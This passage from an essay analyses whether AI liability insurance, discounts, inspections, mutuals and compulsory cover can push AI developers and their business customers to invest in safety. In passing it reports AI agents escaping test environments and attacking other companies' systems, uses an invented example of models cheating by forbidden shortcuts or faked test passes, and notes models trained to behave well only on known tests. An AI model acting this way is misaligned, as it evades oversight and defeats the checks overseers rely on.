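| 1% of Anthropic's revenue: $670 million | $6.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $27 billion |

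A premium of $2.7 billion from one company would equal almost a fifth of the world market for cyber insurance. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, put that market at nearly $15 billion last year. The $27 billion limit is no more realistic, since Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain the whole private insurance market.

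Releasing a model late may be the most expensive safety measure. Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic has revenue of about $183 million a day. If a two-week delay cut revenue by 5% over those weeks, it would lose $128 million. A $7.5 million discount would pay for about 20 hours of that delay.

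### Who benefits when a developer prevents harm?

An insurer can return only what it saves on claims. In the illustrative table below, a developer has a $300 million insurance limit and can pay a further $100 billion itself. To keep the sums simple, there is no retention, and courts hold the developer liable for all the harm.

| Event | Chance per year | Total harm | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims bear |
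|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 10% | $200 million | $200 million | – | – |
| Very large lawsuit | 2% | $5 billion | $300 million | $4.7 billion | – |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $300 million | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| Average per year | | $1.12 billion | $26 million | $194 million | $900 million |
| Yearly saving if safety work halves each chance | | $560 million | $13 million | $97 million | $450 million |

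The insurer gets about 2% of the benefit, or $13 million. Even if it passed all of this on to the developer, the discount would affect the developer's decision only if the safety work cost between $97 million and $110 million. A $200 million programme would still be a bad investment for a developer that counted only its own losses, even though it would be an excellent one for society.

The figures are invented, and a different chance of catastrophe would change the shares. But the insurer pays the same $300 million whether a disaster causes $5 billion or $1 trillion of harm.

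The assumption about courts is also generous. If criminals used a model to help build a weapon, a court might hold only the criminals responsible. The safety work in the table would then save the developer $47 million a year instead of $97 million, and the victims' share of the benefit would rise to $500 million. Trout and colleagues also estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost economic output, and courts rarely make a defendant pay for losses across the wider economy.

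Some dangerous events may lead to no claim at all. Rooprai and Saini describe agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. The incidents caused no reported damage, so a premium based on past claims might not change, although the next such incident could be much worse. Liability for it is also unsettled. An insurer that looked at the incidents themselves could raise its price immediately, but that price would still cover only the insurer's own share of the loss.

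The same gap affects what a company tells its investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. That is understandable in a document written for investors.

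As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty could justify the $200 million programme even without a discount. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company trying to sell shares has a reason to play these down, whatever it privately intends.

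### Could customers' discounts reward a safer model?

Insurers might influence developers indirectly by charging a business less if it uses a safer model. Developers would then compete for customers who want the lower premium. The low limits on a developer's own policy would not constrain this incentive, because the insurer would be pricing the everyday losses of thousands of customers.

Ross reported that Testudo's quotes already depend partly on who supplies the customer's model. A supplier's record in court is easy to check, but it may reflect copyright disputes more than how well the supplier's models behave.

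Suppose 10,000 vendors use the same model and each pays $15,000 a year for AI insurance. A 10% discount for choosing that model would save them $15 million a year together, five times the middle cost of testing and repairing one release. If AI premiums reach $4.8 billion by 2032, as Deloitte forecasts, and half of that comes from users of the safest models, the same discount would be worth $240 million a year, which starts to look like a serious safety budget.

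Each vendor, though, saves only $1,500. If a vendor spends $100,000 a year on the model, a rival developer could match that saving by cutting its price by 1.5%. Few vendors would choose a model for such a small saving when models differ so much in ability and price. The developer also receives none of the $15 million directly. It has to win extra customers or charge existing ones more, so its reward depends on how it and its customers divide the gains from safety.

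### Tsoy's model of the supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses that division mathematically. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents.

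The provider moves first by deciding how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the provider's safety work and k is the firm's own, both measured in training examples. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general work transfers to the firm's particular task. b is the part of the accident cost that safety work can reduce, β determines how quickly that part falls, and a is the part that no amount of safety work can remove. Tsoy points out that the accident term has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's functions for security breaches.

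Each firm has a target level of safety, at which one more training example costs as much as it saves. The firm adds whatever the provider's work leaves undone:

firm's own work = target − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has already passed the target.

The provider may spend too little on safety work because of how fees are negotiated. Each firm and the provider split the gain from their deal according to bargaining power, taking the other deals as given. If they have equal power and the provider's safety work is worth $100 to the firm, the fee rises by at most $50. The provider has already paid for the work when they negotiate, so it cannot make the firm share the cost. The firms would together be willing to pay for more safety work, but no single negotiation can bring that about.

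The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an invented example to show how much this matters, first with 20 firms and then with 100. In the example, ρ is ½, β is 1, and a training example costs every firm one unit of money. The firms hardly compete, and each has a target of 20.

| | 20 firms: provider gets half the gain | 20 firms: best for the industry | 100 firms: provider gets half the gain | 100 firms: best for the industry |
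|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's work, n | 25 | 100 | 464 | 737 |
| What it is worth to each firm, √n | 5 | 10 | 21.5 | 27.1 |
| Each firm's own work | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Final safety level | 20 | 20 | 21.5 | 27.1 |

With 20 firms, the provider does only a quarter of the work that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so the chatbots end up just as safe, but the industry wastes money because 20 companies repeat work that the provider could have done once. With 100 firms, the provider serves so many customers that its own work exceeds the firms' target, and they do nothing themselves. The provider's underspending then makes the chatbots less safe for the public, and reducible accident costs per unit are 26% higher than at the industry's best level.

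Tsoy finds that competition, by contrast, generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The provider spends more on safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token, because a charge per token discourages firms from using the model.

### Adding an insurance discount to the model

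Tsoy does not include insurance, but the formulas show what a discount might do. Suppose insurers cover 28% of accident costs, the share that cyber insurance covers in the average breach, and charge every firm the same premium. A firm then saves only 72% of the accident costs that its safety work prevents. If insurers switch to risk-based pricing, the firm also saves the other 28% through lower premiums, which raises its total savings by 39%.

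With 20 firms, the switch raises each firm's target from 20 to about 23.6. The discount makes the chatbots safer, but the firms, not the provider, do all the additional work. While firms are still adding their own safety work, the provider's work only saves them the cost of doing it themselves, and that cost does not depend on the size of their insurance bills.

With 100 firms, the provider responds by increasing its own work by about 24%, from 464 to 578, and the final safety level rises by 12%. The indirect route therefore looks most promising for a widely used model whose customers do little safety work themselves, which is probably true of many small businesses that use a frontier model.

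The model gives less support to the hope that developers will compete for discounts. Tsoy's appendix suggests that adding rival providers would lower fees but leave safety spending unchanged. However, that version pairs firms with providers at the start, regardless of safety, so it largely rules out the kind of competition that a discount is supposed to create. If a visible safety score helped a developer win customers, its safety spending could rise by more than Tsoy's formulas imply.

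Moving liability to the provider might not help either. Tsoy finds that if a law merely divides existing accident costs between the provider and the firms, the provider raises its fees and nobody spends more on safety. Adding new liability can increase safety spending, but it also makes the product less profitable, which works against the increase. Sellers reports that Anthropic offers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no maximum. If an indemnity only transfers a cost that the customer already faced, Tsoy's result suggests that it will mostly change the price.

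Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy also assumes that safety work never makes the product less useful and that AI does not let one firm drive out its competitors. These simplifications are reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot, but they make the model a poor guide to whether a developer will spend enough to prevent a disaster.

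### What if insurers exclude the model's failures?

Customers' discounts depend on their insurers covering losses that a safer model would prevent. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude shared losses that they cannot currently insure, such as those caused by failures of upstream model providers.

For example, an insurer with 3,000 customers, each paying $15,000 a year, collects $45 million annually. If 80% of those customers are split evenly among three models, 800 rely on each. A defect in one model that costs each of its users $100,000 would cost the insurer $80 million at once, nearly two years of premiums.

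If a policy excluded every loss that began with a model's mistake, there would be no discount for using a safer model. Such a policy would also be hard to sell, because vendors want to insure against losses such as a chatbot inventing a refund, and those errors usually start in the model.

An insurer could instead exclude only defects that affect many customers at once. It would still pay for isolated mistakes, so a model that made fewer of them could earn a discount. But someone would have to establish which kind of failure had occurred. Trout and colleagues say that insurers cannot enforce exclusions for upstream failures without suitable logs, so a customer would need records showing whether the fault lay in the model, the customer's instructions or a tool the agent used.

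An insurer might restore some of the excluded cover, or charge less for it, if the developer let independent auditors examine the model and its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers need reliable ways to verify developers' safety claims, because public information leaves out too much. They also want governments that buy AI to require frontier developers to carry explicit AI cover, which would give those developers a stronger reason to satisfy an insurer.

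The cost of such an audit looks small when many customers share it. If a model has 10,000 insured business users, a $3 million assessment and repair programme costs $300 per user, or 2% of a $15,000 premium. The developer might pay the full cost itself, since audited models could raise its sales. An increase of 0.01% would bring Anthropic an extra $6.7 million a year at its third-quarter pace.

The insurer would gain less than this suggests. If an audit halves the chance of a shared defect, it halves the average loss, but the insurer still needs enough capital to pay $80 million if the defect appears. An audit also becomes outdated when the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, and want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold. An insurance policy usually lasts a year, so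 the insurer would need a way to change the terms when the model changed.

### How much is a better-behaved model worth?

Even if one model did much better than another in tests, an insurer could not tell from that difference how much less to charge for it. Suppose testers give three models the same tasks and count how often each one cheats by taking a forbidden shortcut to finish.

| Invented model | Share of runs in which it cheats |
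|---|---|
| Model A | 1% |
| Model B | 10% |
| Model C | 60% |

If models B and C came from the same developer, an insurer that asked only which company supplied the model would miss a sixfold difference. The insurer would need to know the exact version and check whether the customer later switched to a cheaper one.

The insurer would need to know what share of claims results from cheating before it could price the difference between models, so it could not simply charge 60 times as much for model C as for model A. Suppose a start-up whose insurer expects $7,300 a year in claims switches from model B to model A, and claims from cheating fall by 90%, in line with the test results. The switch saves the insurer about $66 a year if cheating causes 1% of expected claims, and about $3,300 if it causes half of them. The same test scores could therefore justify a discount of under 1% or one of up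 to 45%.

The insurer would also need to know how serious the cheating is. An agent that fakes a passing result on a software test may waste an afternoon, or it may put a dangerous fault into a hospital's system. The insurer would also need to know what the model is allowed to do, because a model that cheats often but can only draft emails for a person to check may cost an insurer less than a better-behaved one that can move money.

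Even a measure that predicted claims well might stop doing so once money depended on it. If insurers based discounts on a known set of scenarios, a developer could train its model to behave well in those scenarios without making it more honest elsewhere. Insurers would need tests that developers had not seen. They would also have to keep comparing the scores with actual claims, which would require recording which model each business was using when a loss occurred.

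## Can insurers bring about safety work by means other than discounts?

A discount cannot exceed the premium, and most AI premiums are small compared with the cost of safety work. But an insurer can also refuse to sell a policy, and a company that cannot get cover may lose business worth many times the premium.

### Refusing to insure

Oil tankers must carry liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Shipowners stopped taking the cargo because they could not unload it without insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

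Insurers can demand precautions, as cyber insurers eventually did with multi-factor authentication. AIUC already does so for AI, and Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about how a business governs its AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, urges insurers to make sound risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. Trout suggests insurers could insist on particular defences against instructions hidden in the text an AI agent reads.

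Suppose the start-up from the earlier cases could win a contract worth $60,000 a year in profit, before it pays for insurance or safety work. The customer insists on AI cover, which costs $15,000, and the safety work costs $40,000. For simplicity, the table ignores the losses the work would prevent.

| What insurers offer | What the start-up does | Safety work | Premium | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
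| 40% off for safety work | Does the work | $40,000 | $9,000 | $11,000 |
| 40% off for safety work | Skips the work | – | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| No cover without safety work | Does the work | $40,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| No cover without safety work | Skips the work and loses the contract | – | – | $0 |
| One lax insurer charges $25,000 | Skips the work | – | $25,000 | $35,000 |

Even with a 40% discount, the start-up is $34,000 better off skipping the safety work. If every insurer refuses to cover it without the work, it does the work, because it then ends up with $5,000 instead of nothing.

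A single lax insurer is enough to undo this. The start-up would rather pay that insurer up to $55,000, more than three times the normal premium, than do the work and buy the cheaper policy. The customer could prevent this by naming the standard in the contract as well as asking for proof of insurance. The pressure would then come from the customer, and the insurer would mainly help check that the start-up met the standard.

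Refusing cover also fails if the customer does not ask for AI cover, because the start-up can go without it. If the contract were worth only $50,000, the start-up would turn it down, which would prevent accidents only because nobody would be using the agent.

CSIS argues that American insurers are now refusing AI cover in the way that does least to encourage safety work. More than 60 groups of property and liability insurers have filed AI exclusions, most of them using standard wording that applies however careful the customer is. A company can regain cover by doing safety work only if an insurer offers it those terms.

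Frontier developers would lose little if insurers refused to cover them, because few customers could make them buy a large policy and the developers can pay most claims themselves. According to Trout, the largest would probably use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Alphabet and Microsoft already own captives.

### Paying for inspections

HSB, which now sells AI cover for small businesses, began in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Boilers often exploded then. According to the company history published by HSB's owner, Munich Re, the founders reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, and that insurance would give owners a reason to have them inspected. They thought insurance would also guarantee the quality of the inspection, since the insurer would pay if its inspector missed a crack.

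Boiler insurers spent far more on inspection than AI insurers could now afford. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, from about 1916, put inspection at roughly half of all premium income. Inspectors found about 179,000 defects in 1915, some 22,000 of them dangerous. Smith's *Boiler and Machinery Insurance* reports that a group of American insurers spent 41.3% of boiler premiums on inspection and 12.3% on claims from 1937 to 1941. For machinery such as turbines and motors, they spent 18.1% of premiums on inspection and 27.2% on claims.

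These insurers gave no discount for safety. Smith explains that they charged every customer the rates in a manual, regardless of past claims or precautions. They relied instead on engineers, who visited regularly and could suspend cover on the spot if they found a boiler dangerous.

Fitch says experience had shown that inspection reduced losses, and that an insurer which cut its inspection budget risked a proportionally larger rise in claims. This is an industry insider's judgement, not a controlled comparison, though it is plausible for boilers, because engineers can see cracks in them. Fitch also describes a case in which government, rather than insurers, oversaw boiler safety. Most railway locomotives had no boiler insurance, and their boilers exploded often. After a federal commission took control of their design and inspection, the number of explosions seemed to fall.

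The table applies the 41.3% share to the three companies from the earlier cases.

| | Start-up | Mid-sized vendor | Large enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI premium | $15,000 | $75,000 | $250,000 |
| Inspection budget at 41.3% | $6,200 | $31,000 | $103,000 |
| Certificates and audits | $20,000 | $100,000 | $310,000 |

The start-up's $6,200 would pay for only about six days of an engineer's time, but it is more than a 25% discount is worth ($3,750), and all of it would be spent on safety.

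An AI insurer could not spend this much without raising its prices. If AI insurers pay out 48.9% of premiums in claims, as American cyber insurers did in 2024, the inspections would have to prevent about 85% of claims to cover their cost. Boiler owners were willing to pay for inspection in its own right because, as Fitch points out, a manufacturer gains more from avoiding an explosion than from being compensated for one. AI customers might also be willing to pay for inspections, since they bear most of their own losses, but they would mainly be buying a safety service, with some insurance included.

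Inspection is also cheaper per customer when customers are alike. Fitch notes that small, scattered boilers cost more to inspect than boilers in large groups. Most AI agents run on a few models, so an insurer could share much of the testing across customers. With 1,000 customers like the start-up, it would have $6.2 million a year to test the models and tools they have in common. It would still have to check each customer's permissions and approval steps separately.

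### Do insurers know enough to regulate?

The best-known argument for giving insurers a role in regulating safety comes from *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012). Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers are often better than government at collecting the information needed to set standards, decide who may take part in an activity, check the results and settle what injured people should receive. In their view, the law in some areas then needs only a simple rule, such as making the injurer always liable or never liable, and companies turn to their insurers for safety instructions as well as cover. They suggest extending this approach to food safety, consumer protection and financial statements. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance.

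Insurers have a reason to learn about AI risks because they lose money when they misjudge them, but so far they seem to know less than their customers do. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, which found that underwriters collect little data on how customers use AI and often cannot tell whether a customer uses it at all. Gallagher Re has warned that insurers cannot evaluate the most capable models while developers restrict access to them. Boiler insurers got their information by sending engineers into the boiler room. Without similar access, an AI insurer has no advantage over a government regulator, which could at least demand access by law.

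### Paying for research

Insurers have also paid for research that helps everyone. They helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical equipment was starting fires, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. The institute crash-tests and rates cars, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout and colleagues say that this work contributed to a 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads, better medicine and stricter laws must have contributed too, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the insurers achieved.

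An insurer with competitors has little reason to pay for safety research alone, because the competitors can use the results for free. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention, because they keep the benefit. Competing insurers can share the cost, and Trout and colleagues recommend a joint research body for AI agents.

A research body funded by insurers would have little money at first. If AI insurers together collected an illustrative $50 million a year in premiums and gave the body 1%, it would have $500,000 a year, a tenth of what METR said each of its main lines of work could use in 2026. If premiums reach the $4.8 billion that Deloitte forecasts for 2032, the same 1% would bring in $48 million a year, about as much as Nvidia's pledge to British researchers.

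### Making companies pay for one another's accidents

Besides ANI's refunds, another arrangement gives American nuclear operators a reason to care about safety at one another's plants. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. These payments are called retrospective premiums. With 95 reactors in the scheme, they could raise about $15 billion.

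Suppose the chance of an accident large enough to require the full payment is 1 in 1,000 each year. The expected cost is then $158,000 a year per reactor. A joint inspection programme that halved the chance would save $79,000 a year per reactor, or $7.5 million across the industry. Operators would therefore profit from sharing the cost of a $5 million programme that none of them would pay for alone.

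The operators also own a mutual, an insurance company that belongs to its policyholders. It alone provides the $1.06 billion of property cover that each site must have for cleanup after an accident. Trout reports that nearly all prominent cases of insurers successfully acting as regulators involve mutuals. Members know the business, can put pressure on one another and get back any surplus. These successes may not be typical, since scholars are more likely to write about a mutual that worked.

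Trout proposes a similar mutual for frontier developers. It would cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure, and member companies could lend it engineers. Trout and colleagues also list a mutual among the options for insuring AI catastrophes.

A mutual can weaken its members' incentives to invest in safety if it does not police its members. Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and one of them could spend $100 million to prevent $300 million of expected losses. It would make the investment if it bore its own losses, but in the mutual it would save only $60 million, so it would not. The other four would save $240 million between them, so they have good reason to insist on the investment, but they must be able to see what the fifth is doing and make it pay or comply.

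Insuring and inspecting one another may be harder for AI developers than it was for electricity companies, most of which served separate regions. AI developers compete for the same customers, and inspections would expose their most valuable secrets to one another. There are also few of them, and five developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but paying it might bankrupt a smaller developer.

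Trout also warns that an insurer covering the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping normal practice undemanding. This is possible where a company is liable only if it was negligent, because courts largely judge its care against normal practice in the industry. Trout therefore recommends strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

### Making insurance compulsory

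Frontier developers are unlikely to form such a mutual unprompted. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout would limit the requirement to the few frontier developers and to named catastrophic risks, with cover of about $2 billion or more each. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer it owns, because insuring itself would not bring in an outside inspector.

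This would make discounts worth much more. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of such cover. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and a 25% discount would be worth $30 million to $50 million. In the middle case from the earlier estimates, a developer spends $12 million a year on testing and repairing four releases. The discount would pay for all of that, but not all of the $58 million in the high case.

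The estimate is generous because part of such a high price covers uncertainty and the cost of capital, which testing may do little to reduce. A mutual insurer would also charge less and return its surplus, so its discounts would be smaller.

Trout expects much less from a law that makes many vendors and deployers buy small policies. Insurers would compete on price and wait for claims data, and few would spend much on inspecting a small customer. Studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews support this view. Insurance seems to have made companies more careful about catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, but to have done little to reduce small, frequent pollution, or even to have made it worse.

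A compulsory policy could also entrench the largest developers. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend at most 0.3% of its revenue on a $200 million premium. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 24% to 40% of it on the same policy. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover if they do less business. That would help, but a small company can still release a dangerous model.

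Insurers might also be unwilling to sell the cover the law requires. Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. The remedy would be to threaten insurers with a compulsory pool, which would charge developers more than a mutual would and so encourage them to form a mutual. Nuclear insurers formed a pool in 1956, but the pool, now American Nuclear Insurers, could at first offer only $60 million per policy and needed almost 70 years to reach $500 million. Congress also had to limit the industry's liability. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, describe the Act's aims as securing money for victims and removing a barrier to private investment. A liability limit makes cover easier to sell, but it leaves the company with no financial reason to prevent harm above that limit.

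### Making companies liable for more

Stricter liability would raise premiums without forcing anyone to buy insurance. But even if it doubled the start-up's expected claims, and the premium doubled to $30,000, a 40% discount would save $12,000, which is less than the $20,000 cost of the certificate.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the more ambitious proposal that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was also risking a catastrophe. The company would then pay for that risk in advance, since a court cannot make it pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the court.

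The invented frontier developer in the previous section shows how large these damages might be. The uncompensated losses from the catastrophe it might cause average $900 million a year, and it has a 2% chance each year of a $5 billion lawsuit. If that lawsuit arose from the same dangerous conduct, a court would have to add $45 billion in punitive damages ($900 million ÷ 0.02) to make the developer bear the $900 million on average. Safety work that halved both risks would then save the developer $547 million a year instead of $97 million, so the $200 million safety programme would change from a bad investment to a very good one.

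Hardly any of this incentive would come through the premium. The $5 billion lawsuit already exhausts the developer's $300 million policy, so the insurer would pay no more than before. Punitive damages could support larger discounts only if the law required much higher policy limits, and some American states do not let insurance cover punitive damages.

The proposal also requires courts to estimate the annual chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $4.5 billion. And a developer might learn to prevent the smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely.

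### Allen's four proposals

Gregory Allen's CSIS paper takes a less coercive approach. Allen wants government to make AI easier to insure, so that insurers can set conditions instead of withdrawing. Each of the four proposals adapts an institution from another field.

| Proposal | Model | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|
| National database of AI incidents | Confidential reports of near misses in aviation | Insurers have too little data on losses |
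| Working group of state and federal officials on AI exclusions | Lloyd's rules on silent cyber cover | Companies do not know what their policies cover |
| Government cover for the largest losses | Nuclear liability law | Private insurers cannot pay for a catastrophe |
| Licensed organisations that verify AI systems | Government vetting of anti-terrorism technology | Insurers cannot see how careful a customer is |

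The incident database is the cheapest of the proposals, and the others depend on it. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily, with their names removed and some legal protection. The law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. If reports recorded the model version and its safeguards, insurers could eventually learn which test results predict losses, which they need to know to set discounts. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurance can regulate AI, also want compulsory incident data.

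The working group would recommend limits on exclusions, map the gaps in cover and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their customers would at least know to look for separate cover.

For catastrophes, Allen favours layered cover, as in nuclear insurance, with private insurers paying first, the industry second and government last. In one version, private insurers cover about the first $500 million, and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars covers losses above that. Allen would prepare the scheme now but wait for better data before starting it, and argues that it would cost nothing if it were never needed. Here Allen overlooks the scheme's effect on behaviour, since Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance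 programme, which they call a subsidy, has created moral hazard.

The fourth proposal has advanced furthest. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027, and courts will give weight to their findings. A bill in Ohio would go further and create a presumption that a company is not liable for a kind of harm that a verifier had checked for, unless there was strong evidence of deliberate misconduct or deception. A draft federal bill would require large frontier developers to hire a verifier every six months. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea and paid for Allen's paper.

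Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, which is the same conflict of interest that compromised the credit-rating agencies. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would stop some abuses, but a verifier that gave a developer a failing result could still lose that developer's next contract.

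Ohio's approach would also conflict with stricter liability. If courts presume that a verified company is not liable, its insurer expects to pay less and can charge less, even if the company has just as many accidents. The company might value that protection far more than any discount for testing, but its victims would bear part of the cost.
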